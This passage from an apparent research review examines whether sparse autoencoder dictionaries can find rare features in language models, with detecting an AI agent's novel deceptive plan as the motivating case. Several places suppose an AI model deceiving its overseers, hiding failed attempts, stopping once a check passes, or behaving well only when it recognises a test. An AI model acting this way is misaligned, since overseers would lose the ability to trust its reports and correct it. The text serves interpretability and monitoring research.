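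For every pair of atoms, the training data must also include each one without the other in at least a fixed share of cases. If trees and sidewalks always appeared together, no method could tell them apart. Dictionaries do merge concepts in practice. One latent in a 4,096-latent dictionary fires on transformations in mathematics, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, which a 131,072-latent dictionary represents separately. Similarly, if every false statement in the sample came with an attempt to hide it, a dictionary might learn one latent for both, which would be misleading when a model did only one of them.

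A numerical example shows how far the guarantee reaches. Suppose that the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i². T(m) is then roughly proportional to 1/m, and the condition becomes

i ≤ √(m/C)

Even if C were 1, which is smaller than the value in the proof, the theorem would guarantee only the 128 most common atoms for a dictionary with 16,384 latents. Guaranteeing the 10,000th would take 100 million latents. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found that SAEs recovered a much larger share in simulations, so training probably recovers more atoms than the theorem guarantees. But an atom that never occurs in the data has pᵢ = 0, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a latent for it, however large the dictionary.

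It is also unclear whether trained SAEs meet the theorem's other conditions. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers know little about whether the directions SAEs learn have small enough overlaps for the sparse solution to be unique. The usual encoder has the limits that O'Neill and colleagues proved, but a more powerful one may not solve the problem. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known, correlated features. They found that one design with a more powerful encoder improved its reconstructions by exploiting noise from superposition, without learning the true features.

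*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tests SAEs on real activations as well as artificial data. It compares trained SAEs with versions whose directions or firing patterns were restricted to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones, and did about as well at detecting concepts and changing the model's output. A dictionary can therefore have readable labels and practical uses without having found the model's features.

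### Tests across dictionary sizes and training data

Nobody has a list of a real model's atoms to compare a dictionary with, so Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested the theory indirectly. If larger dictionaries keep the most common atoms and add rarer ones, many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different data should also share latents for the atoms that are common in both datasets. The theory also predicts that broad latents lost to feature splitting will return in large enough dictionaries.

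The tests used two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, which search systems use to find texts with related meanings. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg collected about 90 million of these vectors for each model, mostly from question-and-answer datasets, and trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. They counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and allowed each latent only one match per comparison.

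| Latents in the smaller SAE | Larger SAEs compared | Gemini directions found in all of them | Nemotron directions found in all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48.5% | 38.9% |

The result for 4,096 latents strongly supports the theory. Two random directions in spaces of 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions would almost never have a cosine near 0.7, so independently drawn random dictionaries would fail this test, although they do well on the usual measures. A cosine of 0.7 is still a fairly loose match, since the two directions share only about half of their squared length. The result also depends on how many latents an SAE may use at once. The theorem requires this number to equal K, which is unknown. When the 4,096-latent SAEs used 128 latents per text instead of 32, the shares fell to 58.7 and 63.6 per cent.

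The figures for SAEs with 32,768 latents are less encouraging. These SAEs only had to match two larger dictionaries, but more than half of their directions were missing from at least one. The theory can explain this, because a larger dictionary includes more of the rare atoms, whose recovery is less certain. But the low figures would also fit a model with a stable core of common features and no definite list beyond it. Retraining from a different random start changes many latents too.

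Dictionaries trained on the same data could agree because of the data and not because of the model, so Peng, Kleinberg and Garg also trained 16,384-latent SAEs on five collections of text, including one pair that separated datasets built from Wikipedia from the rest. Between 26 and 59 per cent of SAE directions matched across collections, compared with at most 15 per cent, and typically about 1 per cent, of principal components (the directions along which a set of vectors varies most). SAE directions therefore depend much less on the choice of text than principal components do. But all five collections were ordinary text for search and question answering, so the test did not include a shift as large as the one from everyday text to an AI agent deceiving its overseers.

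Embedding models also differ greatly from such an agent. They produce one vector for a finished text, and they don't write, act or pursue a goal over many steps. An agent's activations change from token to token and may carry information about its plans for later steps. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg suggest testing the theory next on residual streams, the running activations that pass from layer to layer in a language model. If the theory held there, it would be much more relevant to plans, although the samples would also have to include the unusual behaviour in question.

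The latents that matched were mostly the common ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg compared how often matched and unmatched latents fired in pairs of collections with no datasets in common, using the lower of each latent's rates in the two collections. When one matched and one unmatched latent were picked at random, the matched one had the higher rate about 84 to 93 per cent of the time. The theory predicts this, but it means the evidence for stable features comes mainly from frequent ones. A feature specific to a new kind of deception would probably be among the rarest in any ordinary sample of text.

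## The view that dictionaries lack directions they rarely saw in training

A pessimist can accept that a model has stable features and recombines them, yet still expect any dictionary that is practical to train to contain only the common ones. The atomic theory gives this view some support, because its recovery theorem offers no guarantee for an atom that never occurs in the dictionary's training data. A new deceptive plan could then consist entirely of features the model has had since training, some of which have no latents in the dictionary.

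### How many features may be too rare to find

Chris Olah made this argument in the July issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), soon after his team trained its largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. The dictionary had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and where its streets cross. Olah assumed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggested at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary had found, all of them correspondingly rarer in text.

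Olah used the term "dark matter" for rare features that researchers have not yet extracted. Later work uses it for everything a dictionary leaves unexplained. Olah thought the rare features might be the vast majority of a model's features, and that extracting those below some level of rarity might be effectively impossible without a breakthrough. He compared dictionary learning to a telescope that first showed the brightest stars and now shows fainter ones, while much of the sky may stay dark. He left open whether someone will find a method orders of magnitude more efficient.

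A weak point in the argument is that it infers that a model has a direction for something from the fact that the model knows about it. A model might answer a question about a coffee shop without having a direction for that shop, for example by combining features for the street, the neighbourhood and the trade. Olah also wrote that rare features matter less because they seldom come up. That is reasonable for explaining a model's typical behaviour, but not for catching a plan that it forms once in a million tasks.

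### How common a concept must be to get a latent

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) measured how many concepts the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries covered. They gave the model a short prompt ending in a concept's name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude wrote a label for each latent, and a person judged whether any label specifically picked out the concept. A label about mid-20th-century physicists barely counted if it added "especially Richard Feynman", and did not count without that addition.

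Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but the dictionary of 34 million latents had latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs.

Templeton and colleagues then tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They compared whether each dictionary had a latent for a concept with how often the concept's name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Elements mentioned often almost always had a latent, and those mentioned rarely did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept became more likely than not to have a latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. A latent counted as live if it fired at least once in a test on 10 million tokens.

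| Latents in the dictionary | Share that never fired | Live latents | One over the number of live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | Once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | Once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | Once in 12 million tokens |

A simple model in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) explains why frequency matters so much. Suppose that feature i is present in a share pᵢ of activations, always at strength 1. If the dictionary has no latent for it, each occurrence adds 1 to the loss. If it has one, each occurrence adds only the sparsity penalty λ. On average, the latent therefore saves

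pᵢ(1 − λ)

Training that minimises the average loss will assign latents to the most common features first. In many collections of text, the n-th most common item is about 1/n times as common as the first, a pattern known as Zipf's law. If concepts follow this pattern, a dictionary with N live latents will lack directions for concepts rarer than a threshold frequency proportional to 1/N. Templeton and colleagues suggest the same explanation, though only as speculation.

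Now take a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live latents before it is likely to have one for that concept, or 85 times as many as the largest dictionary had. If an SAE must also meet each concept a fixed number of times to learn it, the training data has to grow 85-fold as well. The compute needed is proportional to the number of latents times the amount of data, so it grows by a factor of

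85 × 85 ≈ 7,200

Templeton and colleagues think that extracting all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training the model, and conclude that the field needs far more efficient algorithms.

Even this estimate may be too low, because it assumes that every extra latent goes to a new feature. Some features may be manifolds, which vary continuously over a curve or surface instead of lying along one direction. An SAE can keep lowering its loss by dividing a common manifold into ever smaller pieces, each with its own latent. In one simulation from the same scaling work, the most common feature was such a manifold, and an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

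Larger dictionaries also match more concepts by chance. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that even an untrained SAE for image models scored better at matching annotated concepts as its dictionary grew. It also reports that matches depended on how common a concept was, which agrees with the results for Claude. Chance matches are probably a small problem for Templeton and colleagues, because they required a label to name the concept.

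A bigger problem is that the SAEs learned from text very similar to Claude's pretraining data, so elements that are rare in one are rare in the other. An element might lack a latent because the SAE had too few examples or because Claude had never formed a distinct feature for it, and the study could not distinguish between these explanations.

### When several latents can stand in for one

Templeton and colleagues point out that a combination of latents can describe a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. A few latents can describe many concepts this way, since five independent yes-or-no properties are enough to distinguish 2⁵ = 32 things, the number of London boroughs.

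Identifying a new concept from a combination of existing features works well when the reader already has a list of candidates. Someone with a map can work out which city two labels describe, but nobody has a list of all possible deceptive plans. Latents for a false statement, a guess about checks and an intention to wait would fit a model that is deceiving its overseers, but they would fit equally well if it were playing a bluffing game or helping someone write a spy novel. The feature that separates these cases may be one that was too rare in training for the dictionary to learn.

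It also matters how the model represents the concept. If Claude represents New York City only as the sum of those two features, the two latents describe that part of the activation completely. If it also has another direction for the city, the latents omit that direction and anything the model uses it for. The completeness study did not test which is true.

### Refusals in a small chat model

An experiment on refusals separated the effect of the SAE's training data from that of the model's by keeping the model fixed and changing only the SAE's training text. The model was Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chatbot that declines harmful requests. The experiment compared two SAEs trained on the same middle layer, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens. One learned from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations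 with chatbots. Both datasets used the model's chat format.

| SAE trained on | Tested on | Average L0 | Variance explained | Rise in the model's prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 0.39 |
| Web | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 0.50 |
| Chat | Web | 71 | 74.2% | 0.62 |
| Web | Web | 63 | 80.8% | 0.28 |

The last column shows how much worse the model predicts the next token when the SAE's rebuilt activations replace the originals. Each SAE did better on its own kind of text, with fewer active latents and more variance explained. But the gap in variance explained was only six or seven percentage points, so someone looking at these scores alone might have thought the web SAE was good enough for chat.

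The experimenters then tested a direction that they knew to be important. The refusal direction is the average activation at the end of harmful instructions minus the average at the end of harmless ones. Removing it from a model's activations makes the model much less likely to refuse. To see how well each SAE captured it, they passed the same instructions through the SAE and subtracted the averages of the rebuilt activations. The constant offset b cancels, which leaves

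rebuilt direction = W(z̄_harmful − z̄_harmless)

where each z̄ lists the latents' average strengths. The chat SAE's version was much closer to the original. Next, the experimenters took the latents whose average strengths differed most and fitted the best weighted sum of them to the refusal direction. It took more than 32 latents from the web SAE to do better than a single latent from the chat SAE.

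The labels differed just as much. Two of the chat SAE's top three latents fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The web SAE's top latent often fired at the end of the assistant's answers, and its second fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The web latent closest to the refusal direction seemed to represent mentions of harm in general, since it fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". On 100 harmful instructions, removing the direction of the best chat latent reduced refusals more than removing that of the best web latent, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself.

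Two further SAEs used the base model, the version before chat training. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat text captured the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text. The choice of text therefore mattered more than the model version. This result also suggests that the base model already had something like the refusal direction, and that the web dictionaries lacked a good latent for it because they saw too few examples of it in training.

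This is strong evidence for the pessimistic view. The model had a direction that affected its behaviour, and a dictionary with decent average scores could approximate it only with dozens of loosely related latents. But the evidence comes from one very small model and one SAE of an older design per dataset. The experimenters did not try wider dictionaries, which might have found the direction in web text too.

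Theoretical work also shows that a dictionary depends on its training data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that a dictionary must meet to be locally optimal, meaning that no small change to it would lower the loss. For example, two latents with closely aligned directions cannot both be optimal if at least one of them is active on every input. SAEs met the conditions on their own training data but increasingly failed them as the test data became less similar to it. Training on the dissimilar data would therefore have produced a different dictionary, even if the model's own features were the same.

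### Adding the missing text

If a dictionary lacks latents because its training data had too few examples, the obvious remedy is to add more. Anthropic tried this with biological weapons, according to a short report in the September 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*. Its dictionary of 34 million latents had few specific to the topic, and the most relevant ones concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things such as bombs and recreational drugs. After the team added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training mix, the latent that best predicted harmful prompts fired on passages about modifying pathogens, for instance to help a virus evade defences. Another important latent fired on text about dispersing viral particles.

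*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes training specialised SAEs on a single subject. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the method uses search tools to collect text related to the subject, and then changes the loss to put more weight on rare concepts. A tilted loss of this kind replaces the plain average over N activations with

(1/t) log[(1/N) Σ exp(t × lossᵢ)]

where a larger t gives more weight to activations that the SAE rebuilds badly. Take two activations with losses of 1 and 3. A plain average gives them equal weight. With t = 1, the one with the higher loss gets e³/(e¹ + e³), or 88 per cent of the weight in each training update.

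O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of exam questions and other medical text. On such text, these SAEs explained about 15 to 20 per cent more variance than Gemma Scope, a public set of general SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Their latents included ones for infectious mononucleosis and for hair cells in the ear, while typical Gemma Scope latents on the same text fired on "often" or on the articles "a" and "an". The paper concludes that a specialised SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features needed for its subject. That goes too far, since explaining more variance does not show that every direction is present.

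Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, kept the general SAE unchanged and trained a small second SAE to predict the first one's reconstruction error on a chosen kind of text. They added the two outputs to get the final reconstruction. The second SAE had only 1,024 latents, with about five active at a time. The table shows the variance explained for Qwen 2.5 7B.

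| Text | General SAE alone | With the second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% |

The score on general text stayed at about 72 per cent regardless of which second SAE was added. Retraining the whole SAE on UN debates raised its score on the debates to 85.0 per cent but lowered its score on general text to 51.5 per cent. A simpler method added 1,024 new latents to the old SAE and trained only those. It did as well on the debates as the second SAE, with slightly more latents active. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from training on the right text rather than from a particular method.

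A dictionary's reconstructions can improve without the dictionary gaining new directions. In an experiment on Gemma 2B with school and college textbooks, further training of a general SAE improved its reconstructions, but its latents hardly moved and kept the same top examples, so a researcher reading their labels would have learned nothing new about the subject. A separate SAE trained on the general one's errors found latents that were rarer in web text and less like the existing ones, although it was slightly worse at preserving the model's predictions.

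### Training on the model's own output

All these remedies require someone to choose a subject. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) instead had each model write the training text for its own SAE, given only the marker that opens a document. Most models produced about 100 million tokens. The idea is that a model's own writing reflects what it has learned, while outside text may contain things it cannot represent well.

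To test this, they trained each SAE twice from different random starts and counted the latents whose directions matched. For Pythia 2.8B, 29 per cent matched when the SAE learned from the model's own text, compared with 13 to 22 per cent for three collections of instructions. But compared with two datasets of ordinary web text, the model's own text gave the lowest share of matches for four of five models. Classifiers did better in 12 of 18 cases when they used SAEs trained on the model's own text.

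This method could in principle catch behaviour that nobody thought to look for, but a blank start is a poor way to bring it out. Only 0.4 per cent of the tokens in Gemma 2B's vocabulary appeared at the start of its texts, so the sample covered few of the ways a document can begin. Cho and colleagues also did not test instruction-tuned or reasoning models. To look for deceptive plans, researchers would have to sample from long tasks with tools and overseers. If a model forms such a plan in one of every 100,000 tasks, at 10,000 tokens per task, they would need about a billion tokens to expect a single example, and they might never get one if the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

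### Learning more from each example

Olah's argument allowed for a better algorithm, and a recent one makes much better use of rare examples. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, begin from the fact that ordinary training corrects a latent's direction only when the feature is present. If it is present in a share p of activations, the average correction is proportional to p, so a feature that is a thousand times rarer is learned about a thousand times more slowly. Their method, BeFOND, rescales the corrections by how often it expects latents to fire. For a single latent with expected frequency π, the rescaled correction is proportional to

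p × (1/π)

When π is close to p, the two cancel, so rare and common features are learned at the same rate. BeFOND also replaces the encoder with sparse coding, which finds the active latents for each sample.

On Gemma 2 2B, BeFOND with about 524,000 latents matched Gemma Scope's SAEs at detecting concepts from single latents after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for Gemma Scope. BeFOND also kept improving as its dictionary grew from 16,000 to 524,000 latents, while the other designs mostly stopped improving.

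*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that ordinary SAEs can reach good reconstruction with far less data than researchers usually use, but that they need more data before retraining reliably yields the same latents. No learning rule can use an example that is not in the sample, and a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens has only about a 0.6 per cent chance of appearing in 6 million.

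### Whether related examples are enough

Researchers cannot oversample a plan that nobody has seen. The natural reply is that they can collect or write many other examples of deception, and that the latents learned from these will also work on the new plan.

Some dictionaries work surprisingly well on inputs unlike their training data. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet were trained only on text, yet the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also fires on pictures of the bridge. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), image classifiers that used SAE latents were more accurate on out-of-distribution images than classifiers that used the original embeddings. The advantage disappeared when the SAEs had no sparsity penalty. However, the classifiers had to recognise known classes, so the test covered only familiar concepts in unfamiliar images.

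The refusal experiment is similar. An SAE trained on only 100 million tokens of users' instructions, without any of the chatbots' replies, captured the refusal direction better than the web SAE did. Its training data had no examples of a chatbot refusing, but the refusal direction is already active at the end of a harmful request, so the data still included activations that contained it.

Other results show that latents for one topic can be of little use for even a related one. Templeton and colleagues found that latents for Python code partly carried over to Java, a related language, but not to Haskell, a more distant one. Before Anthropic added text about biological weapons, its dictionary had latents for bombs and drugs, but they were too broad to be much use for biological weapons. Likewise, the web SAE for Qwen had a latent for harm in general but no good one for harmful requests.

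A broad latent may still work as an alarm. Suppose the direction for a new kind of deceit has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with an existing latent for lying. The latent may fire, which could prompt someone to look more closely. But it captures only 0.5² = 25 per cent of the new feature's squared length, and its label describes the old kind of deceit.

Related examples therefore help to the extent that the model uses the same direction for the old case and the new one. Claude evidently does this for the name of a bridge and a picture of it. Whether it would also do this for a deception written by researchers and one of its own depends on the model, so training the dictionary on more written examples would not change it.

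Written examples can also mislead if they are too similar. As with the trees and sidewalks, an SAE cannot reliably separate features that always occur together, a limit that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also states. If every deception in the sample is obviously staged, the resulting latent might fire weakly or not at all when a model really deceives someone. Researchers can vary the scenes and include honest behaviour in the same settings, but they can't control for differences they haven't thought of.

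Researchers could test the reply directly by leaving one known kind of deception out of an SAE's training data and checking how well latents learned from the other kinds describe it. The refusal experiment comes close to this. Web text contains a lot of discussion of harm but few harmful requests to an assistant, and the SAE trained on it described refusal poorly.

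## The view that there is no fixed list of features to find

Some researchers doubt that a model has a definite set of features. The optimist and the pessimist both assume that it does, and disagree about how much of that set a dictionary captures. The doubters accept that directions describe much of what happens inside a model, but they see no reason to expect a complete list of them, whether the model is doing something new or familiar.

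### The weak and strong claims

Lewis Smith makes the case most directly in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, divides the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. The weak claim is that a model represents some or many of the things it computes with as directions. The strong claim is that it represents all or nearly all of them this way. Smith thinks the evidence for the weak claim is good. More examples do little to support the strong claim, though, because researchers mostly find them with tools that can only find directions.

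Checking every feature for danger works only if the strong claim is true. If a model does part of its work without dedicated directions, an auditor could approve every entry in a perfect dictionary and still miss that part. The auditor also has to assume that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. Smith's counterexample is a program's loop counter, which determines when the loop stops but corresponds to nothing in the input or output. If a model had a direction for something similar, a dictionary might well include it, but the passages that activated it would not reveal its purpose.

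Smith borrows the main argument against the strong claim from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit representations from tacit ones. A chess program may prefer one move to another because it searched 200 moves ahead, without representing its reasons explicitly anywhere. Smith expects the decision itself to be explicit at some point, since something has to select the move. Similarly, many animals behave as if they were trying to maximise their number of descendants, but they do so through many separate habits, with no inner representation of the goal.

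A model might also deceive its overseers this way, through a combination of small tendencies such as leaving out failed attempts and stopping work as soon as a check passes. Some of those tendencies might have latents, but no direction would represent a plan to deceive. Training the SAE on more examples of deception could not fix this, because the model itself would have no such direction.

If the strong claim is true, large enough dictionaries should settle on the same set of directions. In a comment under the essay, Smith reported knowing of no evidence for this, even in toy models. There is now some evidence from artificial data. In one of the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, a TopK SAE recovered nearly all the planted directions. But those data came from a fixed list of directions, so the result shows that an SAE can find such a list when there is one, not that a language model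 has one.

### Training the same dictionary twice

An SAE's matrices start as random numbers, which depend on a setting called the seed. If the model's activations determined a single list of features, the seed should hardly matter. To test this, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the seed differed.

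The latents of an SAE have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the latents of two SAEs one to one and maximizes their average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder's directions and once on the decoder's. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

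Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would remain unmatched however many SAEs were added. Unmatched latents were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label predicted well when it would fire. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10, so someone who had trained only that SAE would probably not have found this feature.

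Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and ones that used more latents at once. Latents that fired most often tended to appear in every run, while the rarest tended to appear in only one. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space but should not be read as a list of the features a model really uses.

Another possible explanation is that the SAEs needed more training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs for Gemma 2 2B shared 2 per cent of their latents with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens when they were trained on 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent when they were trained on 50 million. The paper also proves that runs will converge on the same directions as the data grow if several conditions hold, including that the loss has a single best dictionary, apart from the order of its latents. If several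 dictionaries are equally good, the theorem does not guarantee agreement, however much data is used.

The longest training runs suggest that more data only partly reduces how much an SAE's latents depend on the random seed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for GPT-2 on up to 10 billion tokens. The share of latents that almost never reappeared when an SAE was retrained with a new seed fell at first, then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

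### Latents that break into smaller ones

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units have no smaller parts). Comparing dictionaries trained with different seeds had already cast doubt on uniqueness, and the paper tests the other two properties.

To test completeness, researchers inserted latents from a larger SAE for GPT-2 into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the smaller SAE had lacked that information. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while an SAE with 768 had nothing similar. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but a pessimist who believes in a fixed list would expect that too.

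The test of atomicity is more relevant to whether such a list exists. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions of an ordinary SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and rebuilt each direction from about four of them. It rebuilt the direction for Albert Einstein, for instance, as a sum of directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check that such sums were meaningful, they gave a language model the labels of the parts and asked which of five latents the parts came from. The model chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

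Many latents in large dictionaries therefore seem to be combinations of simpler features. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the latents' directions, and the unexplained part may include something specific to Einstein.

Smith uses an example of coloured shapes to explain how compounds could arise, as do Leask and colleagues. Suppose a model has directions for three colours and three shapes, all at right angles, and represents a blue square by adding "blue" and "square", each at strength 1. A dictionary with these six directions needs two latents for a blue square, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ. A bigger dictionary can have a latent for each of the nine combinations. Its "blue square" latent points halfway between "blue" and "square" and reconstructs the activation by itself at strength √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the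 lower penalty makes training favour the nine compounds over the six true features.

The compounds represent new combinations poorly. If the SAE's training sample had no blue squares, the dictionary would contain only the other eight compounds. The best fit to a blue square with positive strengths would then use "blue circle", "blue triangle", "red square" and "green square" equally and lose a third of the activation's squared length. The model has only combined two familiar features, but the dictionary has no separate latent for either. This weakens the optimistic view, because a model's reuse of its features helps a dictionary only if the dictionary has learned those features.

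The example was built with six true features, so its compound latents do not refute the atomic theory. The theory's uniqueness theorem doesn't apply to the example, because the theorem requires activations for every possible set of features and no shape is both red and blue. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg also found that many directions persist across dictionary sizes, which is evidence against the idea that dictionaries are arbitrary. The results on compound latents are better evidence about what SAE training tends to produce than about what the model contains.

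### What each design can detect

The design of an SAE also affects which directions it finds. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out the assumptions behind each common encoder about the shape of concepts in activation space.

In a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder, a latent's score is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so the boundary between firing and not firing is flat. Such a latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. Suppose a model uses one direction to represent how closely its overseers are watching, where strengths from 1 to 2 mean occasional checks and higher strengths mean constant monitoring. A latent that fires above 1 fires on both, and no such latent can fire only on occasional checks.

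A TopK encoder activates only the latents with the highest scores, so which ones fire depends mainly on the activation's direction. Without biases, doubling an activation doubles every score, so the same latents stay on top. Because the number of active latents is fixed, the encoder also suits concepts that all take up the same number of dimensions.

| Encoder | Concepts it suits | Concepts it tends to miss |
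|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | Those that a flat boundary can separate | Those that need a curved boundary |
| TopK | Those that differ in angle and have equally many dimensions | Those with more or fewer dimensions than others |

Language models seem to have concepts with different geometries. The days of the week form a circle, which needs two dimensions, while other concepts need only one. In experiments on artificial data and real activations, Hindupur and colleagues found that dictionary designs missed concepts that did not fit their assumptions. Their new design, SpaDE, detected concepts the others had missed. Those concepts were already in the activations, so the misses show a limitation of the dictionaries and do not prove that the model lacks a fixed set of concepts. Circular concepts do count against a fixed list of single directions, because a circle is not one direction. Nobody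 would know the geometry of a new deceptive plan beforehand, or which design to use to find it.

### Structure that a model builds from its context

A list learned before a conversation might also omit structure the model creates during it. In the word-grid experiment by Park and colleagues, for example, words developed similar activations only because they were neighbours on the grid.

To measure this, Park and colleagues averaged each word's activations over the latest 50 tokens and calculated a quantity called the Dirichlet energy:

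E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations, and it reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions improved. The model was not just repeating pairs it had already seen, because that would have produced a different learning curve. In a preliminary test, changing the activations along the grid's main directions also changed the model's predictions, so the model probably uses the arrangement.

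The weekday version of the experiment is more worrying for dictionary users. With enough context, the model followed the scrambled order of the days, even though its activations varied less along the scrambled ring than along the usual weekly circle. Training a dictionary to reduce squared error favours directions of large variation, so the dictionary could represent the usual order well and mostly miss the one the model was following.

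None of this proves that the model creates new directions. A flat grid needs only two axes, and a model may already have general-purpose directions for positions, like those Dai and colleagues found for entities and relations. It could place "apple" and "sand" along these, so that only the words' positions would be new. A dictionary might contain both axes, but a label such as "third column" would mean little to someone who had not worked out the grid.

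The standard SAEs that Lubana and colleagues tested reflected the grid only partially. They attribute such failures to SAEs treating each token separately, even though the activations of the previous 500 tokens can account for up to 80 per cent of the variance in the current token's activation. They also proved a limit on sparse codes, which applies when activations near some point can vary in m independent ways and the SAE can use at most K latents at a time. If K is no larger than m and the reconstruction is accurate, some activations close to that point must use different sets of latents. Two neighbouring words on a grid could then have quite different latents, and a researcher comparing those latents would not see that the words were close.

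The experiment does not settle whether a fixed list exists. The SAEs' training data presumably included few random walks over word grids, so they might have done badly even if there is a fixed list. A better test would train an SAE on thousands of different grids and then apply it to a new one. If it had learned latents for rows and columns that also worked on the new grid, the structure would consist of stable directions.

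How much such structure matters also depends on whether models can use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* tested this by asking Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 to apply a rule to the grid, such as naming the word two steps below. They scored about 40 per cent on a grid of 16 words. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some scored above 75 per cent, so the rule was not the main difficulty. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, did better but were still unreliable. A model that planned a deception over many steps might likewise rely more on its written notes than on hidden structure of this kind.

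### Stable subspaces

Defenders of dictionaries have a good reply to the results on seeds, which is that the latents that change between runs tend to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their random start, and estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about 10 per cent in at most 5 per cent. Removing a group of stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents often represented surface details such as word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

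They also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Those SAEs had few stable latents, although many of their latents received labels that scored well. Training a language model therefore creates structure that dictionaries find repeatedly. This is strong evidence against the most radical version of the sceptical view, that every dictionary is just one arbitrary way of dividing up the space.

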